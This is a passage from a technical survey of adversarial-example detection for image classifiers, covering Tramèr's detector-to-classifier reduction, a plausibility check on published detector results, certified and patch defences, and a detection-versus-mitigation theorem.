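Suppose the classifier is robust at $\epsilon/2$ on a natural image $x$ with the right label $y$. The detector then accepts $x$ with that label. If an attacker changes $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ to get $\hat x$, the image halfway between them lies within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels this midpoint $y$ because it is that close to $x$. Because the midpoint is also that close to $\hat x$, the detector accepts $\hat x$ only if the classifier labels it $y$ too. The detector therefore rejects any such altered image that the classifier labels wrongly.

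Turning a robust classifier into a detector lowers clean accuracy. The detector accepts a natural image with the right label only if the classifier is robust on it, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. For example, the best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr considered had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. The resulting detector would have a robust accuracy with detection of at least 79% at 8/255, but it would label only about 79% of clean images correctly, fewer than the classifier does.

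Tramèr states the converse for any distance measure, but the proof relies on an image halfway between the original and the perturbed one. Such an image always exists under $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, but it may not under $L_0$, because two images cannot differ by half a pixel. Any accurate classifier is therefore trivially robust to half-pixel changes, yet the detector built from it would never reject anything, and an attacker could still fool it by changing one pixel.

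### More computation but no more data

The new classifier is too slow to use. At a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour intensities in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, so an exhaustive search would cover about $10^{2931}$ images. A gradient search is faster but may miss the accepted inputs.

Trying such a search can still be informative. The tester starts from an adversarial image that the detector rejects and that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of its original, then uses gradients to look for an accepted input within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If the search finds one with the right label, the construction has worked for that image. If the label is wrong, the search has broken the detector, because it has found an adversarial example within $\epsilon$ of the original that the detector accepts.

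Both constructions leave the trained model unchanged and add computation only at inference. They need no further training data, and Tramèr's argument relies on this. He points to evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for one artificial task, a more robust classifier needs more data however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones.

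Some known limits on classifiers also carry over to detectors. For certain tasks, Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance $\epsilon$. Their result covers classifiers of any computational cost, including the one in Tramèr's construction. A detector with the same clean accuracy must therefore do just as badly at $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr's paper has $\epsilon/2$ here, which appears to be a slip, because a detector has to be robust at $2\epsilon$ to yield a classifier robust at $\epsilon$.)

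### Checking what a detector's results imply

Tramèr proposes the theorem as a sanity check. He imagines one claim that a CIFAR-10 classifier has 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and another that a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. Researchers would immediately doubt the first claim, because the best known figure was about 79%. The second is harder to judge by itself, but it implies the first, so researchers should doubt it just as much.

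Most papers on detectors don't report robust accuracy with detection, but it has a simple lower bound:

$$1-(\text{false-positive rate}+\text{false-negative rate}+\text{error rate on clean images}).$$

The false-negative rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector accepts. An image fails only if at least one of these three errors occurs. Adding the error rates may count some images twice, so the true figure can be higher than the bound.

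Raghuram and colleagues (2021) tested a detector on CIFAR-10 against adaptive attacks with an $L_2$ budget of 4. Their classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images, and the detector missed at most 19% of adversarial images and rejected at most 20% of natural ones. By the theorem, someone could then build a classifier with robust accuracy of at least 1 − (5% + 19% + 20%) = 56% at a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance, so he concludes that the attack in the test was probably too weak.

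The MNIST result is even less plausible. The perturbation budget was 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace the image with a genuine picture of another digit, which a detector can't reject without rejecting natural images.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors, seven of which appear in earlier sections. The others come from Raghuram et al.; Miller et al.; Ma and Liu; Li, Bradshaw and Sharma; Xu et al.; Jha et al.; and Yu et al. The table gives the lower bound from each detector's own results and the accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance, both in percent.

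| Dataset | Detector | Budget | Detector's claim, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse | $L_\infty$ 0.5 | 98 | 94 |
| | Ma (LID) | $L_2$ 4.2 | 99 | 72 |
| | Raghuram | $L_2$ 8.9 | 74 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin | $L_2$ 1.7 | 90 | 66 |
| | Feinman | $L_2$ 2.7 | 43 | 36 |
| | Miller | $L_2$ 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
| | Raghuram | $L_2$ 4.0 | 56 | 10 |
| | Ma and Liu | $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 96 | 85 |
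| | Roth (noise test) | $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 66 | 79 |
| | Lee (Mahalanobis) | $L_\infty$ 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
| | Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | $L_\infty$ 26/255 | 80 | 44 |
| ImageNet | Xu | $L_2$ 1.0 | 67 | 54 |
| | Ma and Liu | $L_\infty$ 2/255 | 68 | 55 |
| | Jha | $L_\infty$ 2/255 | 30 | 55 |
| | Hendrycks and Gimpel | $L_\infty$ 10/255 | 76 | 30 |
| | Yu | $L_\infty$ 26/255 | 7 | 5 |

The results reported for 12 of the 14 detectors imply a more robust classifier than any then known, though none of the papers claims such a classifier. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Tramèr treats the results as claims about every attack within the perturbation budget. Readers tend to take them that way too, but some of the designers may have intended a narrower claim.

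The noise test of Roth and colleagues is one of the two exceptions, but a better attack later cut its detection rate to 0%. Passing the check is therefore no evidence that a detector works, since the check can only identify claims that are implausibly good.

### Newer classifiers and newer claims

Classifiers have improved since Tramèr made these comparisons. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on it for an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness*, a CodeSOTA page that tracks the ranking, lists 66.1% for a model from 2021 and 71.1% for its top model, from 2023. The record is higher, because the page omits a model by Bartoldson and colleagues that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks first.

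This progress barely changes the comparison. The results of Lee and colleagues imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, and those of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma imply 80% at 13/255. Both budgets are larger, and so harder to defend against, than 8/255, where 71.1% is still close to the best. If every classifier figure in Tramèr's table rose by five points, only the claims of Grosse and Yu would no longer exceed them. This estimate is rough because progress varies with the dataset and the norm. The leaderboard's $L_2$ ranking for CIFAR-10 uses a distance of 0.5, so it has no newer figure to compare with Raghuram's claim.

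A fair comparison must also account for training data. The theorem turns a detector into a classifier that uses the same data, so a leaderboard model trained on extra images is a harder standard to beat than one trained on that data alone.

The check also casts doubt on RADAR, the detector that Lapid, Dubin and Sipper trained on orthogonal attacks. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 16/255, they report that about 1% of attacks pass their detectors at a false-positive rate of 5%. Even if their classifiers mislabelled 10% of clean images, the theorem would give a classifier with 84% robust accuracy at 8/255, 13 points above the best figure on CodeSOTA's list. This fits the earlier signs that their attack got stuck. Vashagh and Razavi-Far claim much less for their verifier. It detected 38.83% of PGD images at 8/255 with 5% false positives, and its classifier was right on 93.43% of clean images. The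 theorem's bound is then about 27%, far below the 79% that classifiers already reached at 4/255 in Tramèr's comparison.

The bound can be calculated for NNIF, but the comparison doesn't work. In the adaptive test on CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was 90.81%. If the test had equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 2 × 9.19% = 18.38%. The classifier was right on 92.08% of clean images, an error of 7.92%. Subtracting both from 100% gives a bound of 73.7%.

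But the theorem applies at a given distance, and the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit on the size of its changes. Reporting their average size wouldn't be enough, because robustness at $\epsilon$ has to hold for every change up to $\epsilon$. If the 73.7% held up to an $L_2$ distance of 1.7, it would imply a better classifier than the 66% in Tramèr's table. If it held only up to around 0.2, which is usually enough to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it would be unremarkable. Cohen and colleagues could make their claim checkable by repeating the test at several fixed limits.

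### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not refute any detector. If a detector's astonishing result is correct, its designers have also found a way to build an astonishing, though slow, classifier. Tramèr asks designers to state this implication explicitly so that readers give the claim the scrutiny it needs.

Extra computation may help robust classification more than Tramèr expects. Researchers have used cryptography to construct artificial tasks in which robust classification is possible but takes an impractical amount of computation. A fast robust detector could exist for such a task, since the theorem would only turn it into a slow classifier. Tramèr doubts that classifying photographs is such a task, because human vision seems to handle small changes quickly. He also notes that the classifier constructed in his theorem uses its extra computation only after training, so it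 is presumably weaker than one trained with unlimited computation.

Certified defences allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the quality of an attack. A certified classifier comes with a procedure that can prove that no change to a given image within the budget alters its label. Accepting an input only when the proof succeeds gives a practical version of the detector from the converse theorem. The proof sometimes fails on safe inputs, so this detector rejects more natural images than the ideal one would.

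Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues:

| Detector's $L_\infty$ budget | Certified detector (%) | Certified classifier at half the budget (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37 | 39 |
| 16/255 | 32 | 33 |

The figures agree to within two points, as they would if detection were exactly as hard as classification at half the distance. This agreement describes what current techniques achieve and doesn't follow from the theorem. With unlimited computation, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the budget, so a slow certified classifier could easily beat the fast ones. At the same budget of 8/255, the table shows 33% for the certified classifier and 37% for the certified detector, so rejection adds four points.

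### Patches

The theorem requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and adversarial patches don't have one. A patch is a visible pattern that covers part of an image, such as a sticker or a print on a shirt. The attacker can freely change the pixels inside it, and its size is the number of pixels in one connected area. Suppose an attacker puts a 4 by 4 patch in the top left corner of a 32 by 32 image and then another in the bottom right. Each change has a size of 16 pixels, so the triangle inequality would limit the combined change to 32 pixels, but the smallest square patch that covers both has 1,024.

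Tramèr leaves patches as an open problem, but his argument extends to a detector that withstands any two patches, because it requires only that the detector withstand two allowed changes in a row. Such a detector would yield a slow classifier that withstands any one patch. The classifier would try every possible patch on the input until the detector accepted the result. The argument does not cover a detector designed for single patches.

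There is no theorem to rely on here, so the evidence comes from experiments. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against patches meant to hide people from models that locate them in photographs. The main score was average precision, which is 100 if the model finds everyone without false alarms. Across 11 such models, patches cut the average score to 30.7. The best three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76 when the attacker did not account for them, although PAD took about 30 seconds per image.

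How accurately a defence located patches did not reliably predict how well it protected the model. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. In photographs of printed patches, PAD often misidentified people as patches and removed them, so the model still failed to detect those people.

Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. SAC, which learns to outline patches, was easy to evade. LGS, which looks for abrupt changes between pixels, was also easy to evade because the attacker could make the patch smoother. PAD was the most resistant. They explain that PAD relies on a large image-segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to compute, and that the randomness in another defence, DIFFender, also hampers the attack.

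Those explanations are not reassuring, because attackers have overcome both missing gradients and randomness in earlier defences. PAD's relative strength may therefore reflect the difficulty of attacking it more than any robustness. Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, target properties that patches seem to need, such as unusually strong activations. Zheng and colleagues report that suppressing these properties weakened the patches. That is a better reason for robustness, but both defences were weak even against ordinary patches, with average scores of 56.7 and 58.9.

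Defences that learn from examples also depend on which patches they were trained on. Against one patch designed for clothing, the model scored only 4.2 with SAC as its defence. Retraining SAC on a much wider range of patches, which still excluded that one, raised the score to 71.3. The same retraining raised the score with another defence, Adyolo, only from 18.3 to 22.4.

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) tries to make evasion harder by avoiding a fixed threshold. Its detector marks the first-layer activations above a chosen fraction of the maximum and groups the marked positions into clusters. It repeats this for 20 thresholds between 0 and 0.95, and a small network then classifies the image by how the number and spread of the clusters change across thresholds. A patch made to look normal at one threshold should still be detectable at others. On one set of photographs of people,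 the detector was right about 90% of the time for images with a single successful patch and their clean versions, and 95% of the time for two patches. The second patch was always placed at the mirror image of the first one's position, so the result doesn't show the robustness to any two patches that the extended argument requires.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which minimised a weighted sum of the patch's usual loss and SpaNN's suspicion score. They trained five patches at each of seven weights. As the weight on evasion grew, the patches lost their effect on the model faster than SpaNN lost the ability to detect them, and they conclude that SpaNN is robust. But a fixed weighted sum can fail even when a successful patch exists, as the attacks on later image detectors showed. Marking and clustering also change only in jumps, so the suspicion score may have given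 the attack little gradient to follow. An attack that used selective steps and a smooth substitute for the clusters would be a stronger test.

### Detection and mitigation

A separate line of theory lets the attacker submit any input, with no distance limit. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare two kinds of defence. In both, a trainer publishes a model, an attacker studies it and submits a batch of inputs, and a defender responds.

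- In defence by detection, the defender must raise an alarm whenever the published model makes too many errors on the batch.
- In defence by mitigation, the defender may answer with a different model and needs to raise an alarm only if those answers contain too many errors.

Both defenders must keep alarms on natural inputs rare. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) uses a similar definition of a defence, in which either the model answers correctly or the defender notices the attack.

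For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a detecting defence exists exactly when a mitigating one does. A detecting defender can become a mitigating one by returning the published model's answers along with any alarm. A mitigating defender can become a detecting one by raising an alarm when its answers differ too often from the published model's. Suppose the published model and the mitigating defender are each wrong on at most 20 of 1,000 natural inputs. Each input has only one right label, so they disagree on at most 40, and the alarm can be set to go off above that number. If an attacker submits 1,000 inputs on which the published model is wrong 100 times and the mitigating defender only 10 times, they disagree at least 90 times, which sets off the alarm.

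This proof is efficient, unlike Tramèr's, and needs no bound on the attacker's changes. It does not replace his theorem, because the mitigating defender can still reject inputs. Tramèr's classifier must label every input, and it needs the long search because it cannot reject any.

The proof fails for generative models because a request can have many right answers. Two good models may answer the same request differently, so disagreement is no longer a sign of error. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which mitigation is possible and detection is impossible. Each input has a difficulty level $k$, and a valid answer is itself an input of level at least $k+\lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$, so an answer to an input of level 100 must have a level of at least 110. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds each answer back to the model as the next input until the model fails. The last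 input is therefore too hard for the model. Half of all natural inputs are encrypted, so the attacker encrypts this one as well, and the detector cannot distinguish it from a natural input.

A mitigating defender can handle the same attack by collecting fresh training examples and answering with the improved model. If the original model used $K$ examples, the defender needs only on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ more, as long as the attacker has far fewer than $K$. Detection fails even if the defender has many more than $\sqrt{K}$ fresh examples and the attacker has only a handful.

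The result assumes that standard types of cryptographic tools are secure, and it concerns a task that nobody would meet in practice. It proves that detection and mitigation are not always equivalent for generative models, but it does not prove that they differ for any model in use. Filters on language models have also failed against adaptive attackers, but neither theorem shows that such failures are unavoidable.
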